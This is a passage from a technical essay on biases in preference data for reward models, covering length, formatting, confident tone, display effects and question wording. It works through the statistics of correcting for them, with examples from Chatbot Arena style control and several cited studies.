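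The annotation guidelines may also have contributed to the reversal. Under them, a helpful response avoids "excessive or redundant information", so annotators who marked down very long responses may have been following the guidelines. Annotators with different guidelines might accept longer responses.

### What the reversal does to a linear term

A linear length term, c times the difference in length, assumes that if 200 extra characters help, 400 help twice as much. Suppose instead that length adds 0.5d − 0.05d³ to the log-odds, where d is the length difference in hundreds of characters. Between equally good responses, an extra 200 characters then adds 0.6, so the longer response wins 65% of the time. An extra 400 subtracts 1.2, so the longer response wins only 23% of the time.

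A linear term fitted to such choices depends on which length differences are common. If 90% of pairs differ by 200 characters and 10% by 400, the fitted c is about +0.12 per hundred characters. If both are equally common, it is about −0.16. Two datasets labeled by the same people could therefore give coefficients of opposite sign. Subtracting the first estimate would remove less than half of the length bonus in the 200-character pairs. In the 400-character pairs, it would subtract a further 0.48 from the longer responses, which people had already marked down by 1.2.

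Adding the squared difference doesn't fix the problem, because the length effect has to change sign when the two responses swap places, and d² stays the same. A cubed difference does change sign, but it can create a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. For example, with three equally good responses of 300, 500 and 700 characters, under the formula above the 500-character response beats the 300, the 700 beats the 500, and the 300 beats the 700.

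The reversal could also arise without a cycle if people have an ideal length in mind, perhaps 500 characters for a given prompt, and like a response less the further it is from that length. When two responses differ greatly in length, the longer one is usually far too long, so people would prefer the shorter one. A reward model scores each response separately, so it can learn an ideal length but not a dislike of large differences in length. The Cheems curves group pairs only by the difference in length, so they fit both explanations. Grouping pairs by the length of each response would help to distinguish the two explanations.

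### Three reasons to prefer a longer answer

Raters may prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information, such as a repair step that a shorter guide left out. If so, the effect of length should depend on the request (extra steps help with a repair but not with a request for a date), and padding should not make raters more likely to choose an answer.

Annotators may also use length as a shortcut for judging quality. Someone who can't check a medical answer may take detail as a sign of knowledge, so padding would improve its rating, especially among annotators who don't know the subject. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and report that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short. This doesn't isolate the shortcut, because an answer that is too short may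 also be incomplete, but it suggests that evaluators notice missing text more readily than false text.

Finally, annotators may not have read closely. Length is visible at a glance, so it can influence someone who only skims. Skimmers should also notice fewer errors, and the length effect should shrink as annotators spend more time on each comparison. This explanation seems unlikely for the Cheems annotators, who completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or about 12 minutes each. It is more plausible for websites where anyone can vote.

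Only the first explanation makes the length effect part of the latent reward. All three produce a positive c, so ordinary preference labels can't distinguish them.

### Writing length into the regression

The main example of human comparisons is Chatbot Arena, a free website open to all users, where a person asks a question, receives answers from two anonymous language models and votes for one before seeing the models' names (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In August 2024 LMSYS, the organization that then ran the site, introduced "style control", which adds length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry regression behind the site's rankings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the method and the estimates.

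The starting point is a regression in which each language model m has a single strength, β_m, across all prompts. Style control adds a term for each style feature:

log-odds(left response wins) = β(left) − β(right) + c·z,

where z is now a feature of the pair that measures how much longer the left response is. The regression estimates the strengths and c together. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths, which amounts to predicting votes between responses of equal length.

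Because a model's strength is the same in every vote, c is estimated from variation in length around that model's usual level. Roughly, the regression tests whether a model beats the same opponent more often when its answer is relatively long. If some prompts lead a model to write answers that are both longer and better than usual, c also includes the effect of the better quality.

An analyst first has to choose a unit of length. LMSYS counts tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, while Wen and colleagues count characters. The choice probably matters little for ordinary prose but could matter more when responses mix prose with code or use several languages.

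The next choice is how to compare two lengths. LMSYS divides the difference by the sum of the two lengths rather than using the plain difference, because 20 extra tokens are trivial in a 500-token answer but double a 20-token one. AlpacaEval, a ranking based on model annotators, divides the difference by its standard deviation across pairs and applies tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The table compares these features, assuming a standard deviation of 200 tokens for the last column.

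| Lengths in tokens | Difference | Difference ÷ sum | tanh(difference ÷ 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 520 and 500 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 and 500 | 1,500 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

LMSYS's feature is 1/3 for any doubling of length. It equals the tanh of half the logarithm of the length ratio, so it levels off as the ratio grows, while AlpacaEval's levels off as the difference grows. AlpacaEval's feature has the same value for the first two pairs and nearly the same value for the last two.

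With a positive c, both features predict that the longer response gains from every increase in length, although by less and less. This prediction fits the Cheems result at moderate length differences but contradicts it at very large ones. An analyst can check the prediction by sorting pairs into bands of length difference and estimating a separate effect for each band. This takes more data than estimating a single c but doesn't require assuming the shape of the effect.

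Length may also affect votes more for some prompts than for others. Suppose c is 0.5 for requests for instructions and zero for requests for a single fact. With half the votes on each, a shared c would be roughly 0.25, which would remove only half of the length effect for instructions and would penalize length on factual questions, where it had no effect. Estimating a separate c for each prompt type fixes this if each type has enough votes. LMSYS reports rankings for a separate category of hard prompts but only one set of style coefficients, so its figures don't show how c varies across prompts.

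### What style control found

LMSYS fitted the regression to the human votes with length alone, formatting alone, and both. The formatting features count markdown elements such as lists, headers and bold text, and LMSYS compares the two responses' counts in the same way as their lengths.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
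| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient, and including formatting in the regression barely reduces it. Including length reduces the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031. Responses with more lists also tend to be longer, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with length.

To convert 0.249 into a win probability, we need its unit. LMSYS says that it "normalizes" each feature but doesn't define the operation. Normalizing usually means dividing by the standard deviation, perhaps after subtracting the mean, so the coefficient would be the change in log-odds per standard deviation. When one response is twice as long as the other, the feature is 1/3 before normalization. If the standard deviation is also 1/3, the longer response gains 0.249 in log-odds and wins 56% of votes between equally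 strong models. A standard deviation of 0.2 would give 60%, and 0.5 would give 54%.

The earlier figure of 55% uses the same interpretation. If the normalized feature follows a bell curve around zero, the longer response gets about 55% of votes between equally strong models, averaged over all differences in length. Its share of the raw votes could be higher or lower, depending on whether stronger models write longer answers.

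An effect of this size is modest in a single vote but can change a ranking, because a model tends to have the same style in every vote. If its answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals', it gains 0.249 in almost every vote, enough to separate it from models of equal strength. The overall ranking changed as follows for five of the models.

| Language model | No style control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
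|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The first four models shared sixth place before the correction and ranged from fourth to 18th after it. On hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, even though the formatting coefficients are small. It probably used less formatting than the other models, and when the regression omits length, the formatting coefficients include part of length's effect.

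LMSYS describes the analysis as observational and warns that length may be correlated with quality. For example, writing out the steps of a reasoning problem can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Style control would then take credit away from a model for reasoning carefully. The corrected ranking estimates which models would win if their answers had the same length and formatting. It is a ranking of quality only if length and formatting do not themselves make answers better. LMSYS planned randomized trials to measure these effects directly.

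### The method since 2024

The ranking project has since become a company, LMArena, now called Arena, and style control is still in use. The company has released its ranking code, including the extension that produces the style-controlled leaderboards. The method still divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, according to the company's current account, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang. The 0.249 estimate dates from 2024, and both the models and the voters have changed since then.

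In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, people in these comparisons favored the response on the left and models from the same organization as the one they had been talking to. Since May, Arena's regression has also included a term for each of these biases. The position term is a κ for human annotators, and its sign is opposite to that of the lean toward the second response in HelpSteer2-Preference.

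Other ranking projects have adopted the approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a 2025 ranking based on human choices that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time is a display effect because a slow server can delay a response without changing its text.

The size of the length effect now matters for reward models as well as rankings. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that in July 2026 the company began ranking language models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences.

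### Length and model annotators

Style control followed a length correction for model annotators. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what a model annotator would prefer if both responses had the same length. They fitted a regression that predicted the annotator's choices from the length difference and other features, then set the length difference to zero and predicted the choices again. This raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 and made a model's score less sensitive to instructions to be more or less wordy.

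The higher correlation with the Arena ranking does not show that the corrected scores measure only quality. That ranking was based on human votes from before LMSYS introduced style control, so it still included people's own preference for length. Plausibly, the model annotator favored long responses more strongly than people did, and removing its preference brought the scores closer to the human ranking.

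More recent model annotators may differ. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges, including several released in early 2026. They measured verbosity bias as the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two responses. On MT-Bench, the highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and most were below 0.005.

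If Arena's coefficient of 0.249 is measured in standard deviations, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between votes and length. The highest value in the audit would correspond to a coefficient of about 0.02. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the judges are much less sensitive to length than the people who voted on Chatbot Arena in 2024.

Norman and colleagues caution against concluding that verbosity bias is solved. They used one set of judging instructions and one measure of length, and they measured the bias only on MT-Bench, which is in English. They also suppressed the reasoning that some of the models normally do before answering, and judges that reason first might respond to length differently.

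These results also call for caution because the measure is a raw correlation that doesn't account for quality. A judge could favor padding and still score near zero if the longer responses in the benchmark were slightly worse. The 21 values are also surprisingly close together, ranging only from 0.0004 to 0.0103. With MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02. Judges who see the same pairs and often agree should have similar values, but perhaps not this similar. The way the audit combines the two display orders may be hiding part of the length effect.

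GPT-4o appears more sensitive to length in the Cheems data than in the audit, where its correlation was only 0.0031. The responses it chose in Cheems were 16% longer than those it rejected, compared with 2% for people labeling the same kind of material. Both results can be correct, because the prompts, language and instructions differed between Cheems and the audit. Calculating the audit's correlation for the human labels on MT-Bench would show whether the judges respond to length less than people do on the same pairs, or whether length has little to do with which response is better there.

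## Formatting, tone and the wording of the question

Researchers can separate a preference for length from a preference for what the extra words contain by producing two versions of a response that differ mainly in one attribute. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and flattery. They compared the preferences of people, reward models and language models acting as judges.

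### Pairs that differ in one attribute

GPT-4o first answered a query, then rewrote the answer to add an attribute, for example by using more technical terms, and finally rewrote that version to remove the attribute. The study compares only the two rewrites. A language model that rewrites a text usually changes other things too, and these side effects should roughly cancel when both versions are rewrites.

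Each attribute had 100 queries. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the attributes. The vagueness queries were about language-technology research, so members of the research team, who knew what the study was testing, judged those pairs.

The rewrites isolate the attributes only roughly. In the published example for length, the longer version adds new information by saying that exercise should last 30 minutes a day. The published prompt for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a printing error, but if GPT-4o received that prompt, the structure pairs don't isolate structure.

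People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models chose it in 60.1% on average. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 47.5% on average. Both people and reward models chose the more structured version about 90% of the time. People chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models did so at a similar rate, but the three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

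The bias term here is additive, c·z, with z = 1 for the version that has the attribute and 0 for the other. Because the two versions have nearly the same content, the log-odds of choosing the one with the attribute are close to c. Majority votes exaggerate the size of c. If each person chose the longer version 39% of the time, a majority of three would choose it about 34% of the time. If we treat all pairs as alike and ignore ties, c for an individual annotator is about −0.4 for length, −0.9 for jargon and +1.4 for structure.

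The negative value for length contrasts with the positive coefficient LMSYS found in human votes. One explanation is that extra length often adds useful content in ordinary responses but is mostly padding in these rewrites. The voters and prompts also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the usual length effect is justified by better content.

People did not agree much about individual length pairs. Their agreement score, which counts a two-to-one vote as two thirds, was 71.9%. Three people choosing at random would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes called ties. People leaned toward brevity overall, but the majority label for any one pair is noisy.

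The reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the jargon pairs. If their choices had been unrelated to people's, they would have disagreed in about 49%. So the reward models favored jargon too strongly and also failed to predict in which pairs people would object to it. A single correction to the jargon coefficient would fix only the first problem.

### The imbalance in the training labels

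All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a collection of preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its response pairs. When only one response was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time (log-odds 0.64), and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time (log-odds 0.18). The researchers describe the labels as human, but Skywork pools several datasets, so some may not be people's choices.

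The training labels tend to favor jargon, but people tended to prefer the response with less of it in the rewritten pairs. Jargon may have appeared in responses that were better for other reasons, and a reward model could then learn to reward the jargon itself. Across the five attributes, the average correlation between having more of an attribute and winning was −0.12 for people's choices on the rewritten pairs and +0.36 for the reward models' choices. This difference fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the study did not train comparison models from scratch on balanced data.

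### Retraining on rewritten responses

To reduce these biases, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had a given attribute and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each attribute, added 250 ordinary examples for structure and jargon, and trained the existing reward models further on this data.

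The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals. "Preference rate" is how often the reward models chose the version with the attribute, and "disagreement" is how often the models differed from the human majority.

| Attribute | Change in preference rate | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
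| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The improvement was statistically clear only for jargon and vagueness, and the research team supplied the vagueness labels. For length, the reward models chose the longer version less often, but their agreement with people barely improved.

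The reward models already chose structured and flattering responses about as often as people did, or less, but retraining still lowered those rates. This overcorrection happened because the attribute appears only in the losing response of each new pair, which teaches a reward model to penalize it. Teaching the model to ignore the attribute would also require pairs in which the winning response has it. The size of the penalty depends on how many pairs the developer adds and how long training lasts, not on an estimate of c.

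Training on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the preference rate for length to 45.2% and for jargon to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Using the human rate as the target assumes that people's preference for an attribute is justified. For flattery in particular, a developer might reasonably want a rate below the human one.

### Confident tone

A confident tone can also affect whether annotators notice that a response is wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer in either an authoritative tone or a cautious, uncertain one. The crowd workers didn't see these instructions. One group scored overall quality, another marked errors and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

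| Tone | Factual errors marked by crowd workers | Factual errors found by researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

These figures exclude refusals, which were much more common with the hesitant tone. Confident responses contained more errors than hesitant ones, yet crowd workers marked fewer errors in them. Hesitant responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, but this doesn't easily explain why crowd workers missed so many more of the errors in confident ones.

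If a noticed error lowers a response's log-odds by 2, and the ratios in the table are the share of errors that annotators notice, then an error lowers the log-odds of a hesitant response by 1.14 on average and those of a confident one by only 0.18. Confidence therefore adds 0.96 to the log-odds of a response with an error and nothing to those of an accurate one. A bias term that subtracted 0.96 from every confident response would remove this advantage from the inaccurate ones but penalize the accurate ones. Tone multiplies the weight that annotators give to accuracy, so removing its effect requires knowing which responses contain errors.

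Assertiveness may also add to a response's quality rating. Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues point out that better responses may seem more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which had been through RLHF, was more assertive than another model, Command, at the same level of quality. Because the two models' training was not directly comparable, they call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness.

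Later work supports the general concern but doesn't repeat this comparison of crowd and expert error rates. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that the problem also occurs in languages other than English. In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong answers when it stated them plainly and 34% when it hedged them. By design, hedges appeared only on wrong answers. When the hedges instead followed the AI's own uncertainty, acceptance fell by about 16 points on errors and 18 points on correct answers, although neither drop was statistically clear. Hedging may therefore also lower acceptance by a similar amount whether or not the answer is right.

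### What else is on the screen

Display effects don't all resemble the position term. Some multiply the reward gap:

log-odds(first chosen) = m × (r(first) − r(second)) + κ,

where m works like an annotator's sensitivity in OSCAR, except that it depends on the display.

The other responses on the screen seem to affect a response's score in several ways at once. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to score English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen. Each translation appeared next to different rivals, so the researchers could compare its scores beside stronger and weaker ones. A stronger rival lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average. This additive penalty on the weaker translation slightly widens the stronger one's lead and can't change which of the two wins. A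 translation's position on the screen made very little difference to its score.

The number of translations on the screen had a larger effect. The average score across ten systems, including a human translator, was 72.9 when each translation appeared alone, 79.7 with two on the screen and about 77 with three or four. The gap between the best and worst systems also shrank, from 22 points to between 16 and 19, which corresponds to an m of about 0.8. The effect therefore doesn't cancel when systems are compared, as a uniform rise would.

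The human translator ranked fifth when translations appeared alone and third when three or four appeared together. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive m cannot change a ranking, so the translators doing the scoring might have judged differently when they could see alternatives. The change might also be due to chance, since the published averages have no error margins. The task was scoring translations, so it is uncertain how far any of this applies to people comparing chatbot responses.

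### Rating, choosing and calling a tie

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5 rate single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose the better response in a pair or call the two equal. When the ratings were converted into comparisons, they disagreed with the choices in 58% of 500 comparisons by people and 59.4% of about 42,000 by GPT-3.5.

Much of this disagreement may come from ties and inconsistent raters rather than from the format. A pair that ties in one format but has a winner in the other counts as a disagreement, and ties were probably common because people gave so many responses the top rating of 7. People also change their answers when the format stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favored the same response only 68% of the time.

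Bansal and colleagues then found better evidence of a real format effect. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of several responses. When people evaluated the results by choosing, the choice-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the choice-trained model improved it by 4 points and the rating-trained model by 5. Each format favored the reward model trained in that format, but the one-point difference under rating is too small to make this pattern convincing.

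The ceiling on ratings acts like a small m for good responses, because two responses that both get a 7 show no gap. But the researchers also describe people who rated the denser response higher and then chose the more accurate one when asked to pick between them. In that case, the question format changed the criterion people used. The evidence is a reading of particular examples, and it is unclear how common the change is.

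Whether annotators can call a tie also matters. A simple model of ties has annotators choose the first response with probability σ(Δ − τ), choose the second with probability σ(−Δ − τ), and call a tie otherwise. Here Δ is the reward gap and τ is how reluctant they are to decide. With Δ = 1 and τ = 0.5, they choose the first response 62% of the time, the second 18% and neither 20%. If a developer discards the ties and fits the ordinary model, the estimated gap is 1.23 instead of 1. At this τ, discarding ties multiplies small gaps by about 1.25. Keeping ties in the model avoids this distortion.

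Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested six ways of collecting opinions with 360 people. Participants rated one option with a slider, chose between two, rated several with sliders, or ranked several. The ranking screen had three versions: without ties, with ties, and with ties and adjustable distances between the options. An optimizer used each person's answers to suggest better news summaries or photo colors. Every interface had an "I don't know" option.

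People answered "I don't know" more often when they had to rank options without ties than when the ranking screen allowed ties, so some of these answers probably meant that the options seemed equally good. People marked the most ties when they could also show how far apart the options were. A dataset that omits "I don't know" answers loses mainly close comparisons, and it loses more of them under some interfaces than others.

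People who rated one option at a time went through more rounds than those who chose between two. Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distances for repeated judgments, and two-option choices for when speed matters. The evidence that ranking with distances gives better results is less clear, because not all interfaces used the same optimizer and the preference-based ones discarded ties. The 2022 study involved summaries and photos, not conversations with a chatbot.

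### Criteria and the question asked

Hosking and colleagues also compared two groups of people. The first scored quality by whatever criteria they thought important, and the second checked each response against a list of errors before scoring it. The second group's scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. In their ranking, the Falcon model fell from first to second, and the human-written reference texts fell from third to fifth, which was last. The references had the highest rate of marked factual errors, which may explain their fall, but a small Command model with many errors rose slightly. All the differences were small.

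If a checklist makes annotators care more about errors, the attribute coefficient depends on the question q. The bias term becomes c_q × (z(first) − z(second)), where z could be the number of factual errors and c_q would be more negative after the checklist. The effect of changing the question then varies from pair to pair with the difference in z. The next table assumes that annotators who choose between responses give accuracy twice the weight of detail, while annotators who rate responses do the reverse.

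| First response compared with second | Gap when choosing | Gap when rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 more accurate, 1 less detailed | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 less accurate, 1 more detailed | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| 1 better on both | +3 | +3 | 0 |

Adding a constant can't turn the rating gaps into the choosing gaps, because the first row needs +2, the second −2 and the third 0. Multiplying by −1 would fix the first two rows but reverse the third. Showing each pair in both orders doesn't help, because people apply the same criterion both times. Correcting the gaps requires measuring accuracy and detail in each response, or labeling some of the same pairs under both questions. Even then, someone has to decide which question elicits the right judgments.

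*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats the wording of the question as a tool for designers. The researchers changed only the wording of a preference question to see whether people would judge an agent's behavior by the rewards it collected or by how far it fell short of the best available behavior. An agent that starts in a bad position and then makes no mistakes does poorly by the first criterion and perfectly by the second. The experiment did not test judgments of written responses.

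Asking which response is worse, instead of which is better, could also change the criterion people use. They might give more weight to merits when looking for the better response and to faults when looking for the worse one. Given a detailed answer with one serious mistake and a short, bland one, people could then pick the detailed answer in response to either question. If the wording only reversed people's answers, a developer could correct for it by reversing the labels.

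Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Ou and colleagues asked people for the worse option, so this effect is possible but unmeasured. A team could test it by asking which response is better and which is worse for the same pairs, then counting how often people give the same response as both answers. The team would also need to repeat one of the questions unchanged, because people who agree with themselves only about two thirds of the time would often contradict themselves even if the wording had no effect.

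## Why comparisons alone cannot separate quality from length or style

People favored longer answers among ordinary responses but not among rewritten ones with roughly the same content. Without a control like this, comparisons measure only apparent quality, which is the sum of latent reward and the contribution of length. Collecting more comparisons does not separate the two.

### Two accounts of the same choices

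Take any reward function r and length coefficient c, and choose any number δ. Add δ·z(y) to the reward of every response y, where z(y) is its length, and subtract δ from c. The log-odds of choosing y₁ over y₂ become

r(y₁) + δz(y₁) − r(y₂) − δz(y₂) + (c − δ)(z(y₁) − z(y₂)) = r(y₁) − r(y₂) + c(z(y₁) − z(y₂)).

The δ terms cancel, so every choice probability stays the same. Two accounts that assign the same probability to every choice also assign the same probability to every dataset, however large.

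Suppose responses A and B have rewards of 1.0 and 0.4, and lengths of 0 and 1 relative to some baseline. If c is 0.8, the log-odds of choosing B are 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.8 = 0.2, so B wins 55% of the time. The log-odds are also 0.2 if B has a reward of 1.2 and c is zero. In the first case, annotators often pick the worse response because it is longer, while in the second, B is better and annotators have no length bias.

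Adding a third response doesn't help separate quality from length. If response C has a reward of 0.7 and a length of 0.5, each row below still predicts the same choices among all three responses.

| Length coefficient c | Reward of A | Reward of C | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.35 | −0.3 |

A is the best of the three if c is above 0.2 and the worst if c is below it. The position term κ doesn't have this problem, because an experimenter can swap the order of two responses without changing their text, but can't change a response's length that way.

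### Reward models have the same freedom

A reward model has the same problem, even though it must use one function for all responses and can't give each its own free value. Length is itself a function of the text and is easy to compute from it, so a neural network that can represent r(y) can almost certainly also represent r(y) + δ·z(y), at least closely.

If a developer adds c·z to the log-odds during training and fits c together with the network, every split of the length effect between c and the network therefore gives about the same loss. The split training produces depends on starting values, learning rates and any penalty on large weights. For instance, if c starts at zero and changes slowly, the network will probably learn most of the length effect first, and dropping c after training will then remove very little of it.

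Researchers who study the causal effects of text face a similar obstacle. They would normally measure an attribute's effect by comparing cases that match in every other respect. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) points out that this fails if the cases have to match on the whole text, because identical texts have the same tone and length. The paper gives conditions under which an attribute's effect on readers can still be estimated. For preference labels, this would be the effect of length on choices, and someone would still have to decide how much of that effect is justified.

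### What 48 sets of comparisons contained

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, measured how much information real comparisons contain about c. They wrote short factual answers, each in a terse version and an elaborate one. The only annotators were four open-weight language models, which compared every pair of answers in both orders. The smallest pools had 16 answers and 240 comparisons, and the largest had 80 answers and 6,320 comparisons, about 26 times as many.

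For each pool, they tried nine values of c within 1 of the estimate. At each value they refitted all the rewards and κ, then recorded how probable the best fit made the observed choices. They report the range of the results in nats, a unit of log-likelihood. A fit that is ahead by n nats makes the data eⁿ times as probable, so 1 nat is a factor of about 2.7 and 10 nats is a factor of about 22,000.

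When every answer had its own reward, the range was 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools, including the largest. The algebra guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly shows developers what to expect from their own data. Refitting the rewards for each value of c is essential. An earlier version of the test held them fixed as c changed, which made the fit much worse and falsely suggested that the data favored a particular c.

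Xu and colleagues complain that people who correct the scores of language-model annotators report c as though they had estimated it from the comparisons. They don't claim that the mathematics is new. Statisticians have long known that giving each unit its own free effect makes it impossible to estimate the coefficient of anything that never varies within a unit.

### How the prior chooses c

Software will still return a value for c, because most methods include a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. Xu and colleagues use bell-shaped priors centered on zero for the rewards and for c. If φ is a response's apparent quality, the resulting estimate is

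ĉ = Cov(φ, z) / (Var(z) + 1/(λNτ²)),

where N is the number of responses, λ controls how strongly the prior pulls rewards toward zero, and τ is the prior's standard deviation for c. With many responses or a loose prior on c, the last term is negligible, and ĉ is simply the slope of apparent quality against length.

In the example, the apparent qualities of A, C and B are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 at lengths 0, 0.5 and 1. The slope is 0.2, so the method selects the second row of the table, where all three responses are equally good. If c was really 0.8, the method has removed a quarter of the bias and failed to identify A as the best response.

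The slope of apparent quality equals c plus s, where s is the slope of latent reward against length. Here s was −0.6. The prior in effect sets s to zero, as if longer responses were no better or worse on average, so the whole trend is treated as bias. If longer responses are better, s is positive and the correction removes that part of their quality too. Learning τ from the data doesn't help, because each τ corresponds to a different split between c and s, and the data determine only their sum.

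This also explains why a much simpler method performed as well as the full model in Xu and colleagues' tests. They fitted rewards without a bias term, then subtracted the straight-line trend of those rewards against length. On average, both methods identified 85% of the best responses.

LMSYS's style control can estimate a coefficient because it gives each language model a single strength for all its answers. But if a model's longer answers are better by s per unit of length, the regression again returns c + s.

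### When the assumption helps and when it hurts

Xu and colleagues first tested the correction where they knew the assumption was true. They built pools of 30 answers to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer contained six statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Half the answers also followed each statement with an authoritative-sounding clause that added no content. The researchers assigned these clauses so that their presence was nearly uncorrelated with quality.

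Five of the 15 language models tested were competent but clearly favored the elaborate answers. With the correction, the share of the top five answers that these models found rose by 20 to 32 percentage points. The gain was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 50% to 82%. Only two of the five models had enough pools for a clear statistical result. Most of the stronger models found all five answers without the correction. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly favored the terse answers, the correction lowered the share from 93% to 87%.

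LLMBar, an existing benchmark, consists of pairs of answers in which people have decided which is better. Some subsets deliberately make the worse answer look attractive. In one of these, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while people chose it only 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised the model's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On a subset of ordinary pairs, where the model and people chose longer answers about equally often, the correction changed almost nothing.

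On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to have higher scores. Correcting for length lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the correction lowered the share of the best answers found slightly, from 58% to 52%. Nectar's reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which may favor detail, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean that the correction removed real quality.

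These results are not directly comparable. On LLMBar, the correction learned from the human labels how much weight to give length, so it could have left length alone if length had been a sign of quality. On the other two datasets, it had only the prior. The LLMBar result therefore shows that a length correction can help when human labels are available to guide it, and the SummEval result shows the risk of relying on the prior instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar problem in reward models, where two length corrections more than doubled failures on prompts for which annotators favored the longer response.

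In simulations, the correction helped steadily less as the correlation between quality and length rose, and eventually did harm. The harm began at a correlation of 0.22 when the true c was 0.5, and at 0.60 when it was 3. A stronger bias does more damage uncorrected, so removing it can be worthwhile even if some real quality is removed too. Xu and colleagues warn against using a single threshold, since the point where harm began also changed with the number of responses.

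### Paired rendering

One remedy is to make length vary while quality stays the same. In paired rendering, a researcher

1. writes the same content in a short version and a long version,
2. has annotators compare the two versions with each other in both orders, along with comparisons between different contents, and
3. fits a model that gives each content one reward, which both of its versions share.

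When an annotator compares two versions of the same content, the rewards cancel. If the versions differ in length by one unit, the log-odds of choosing the longer version are c + κ when it comes first and c − κ when it comes second. Suppose annotators choose the longer version 80% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.85, so c is their average, 1.12, and κ is half their difference, 0.27.

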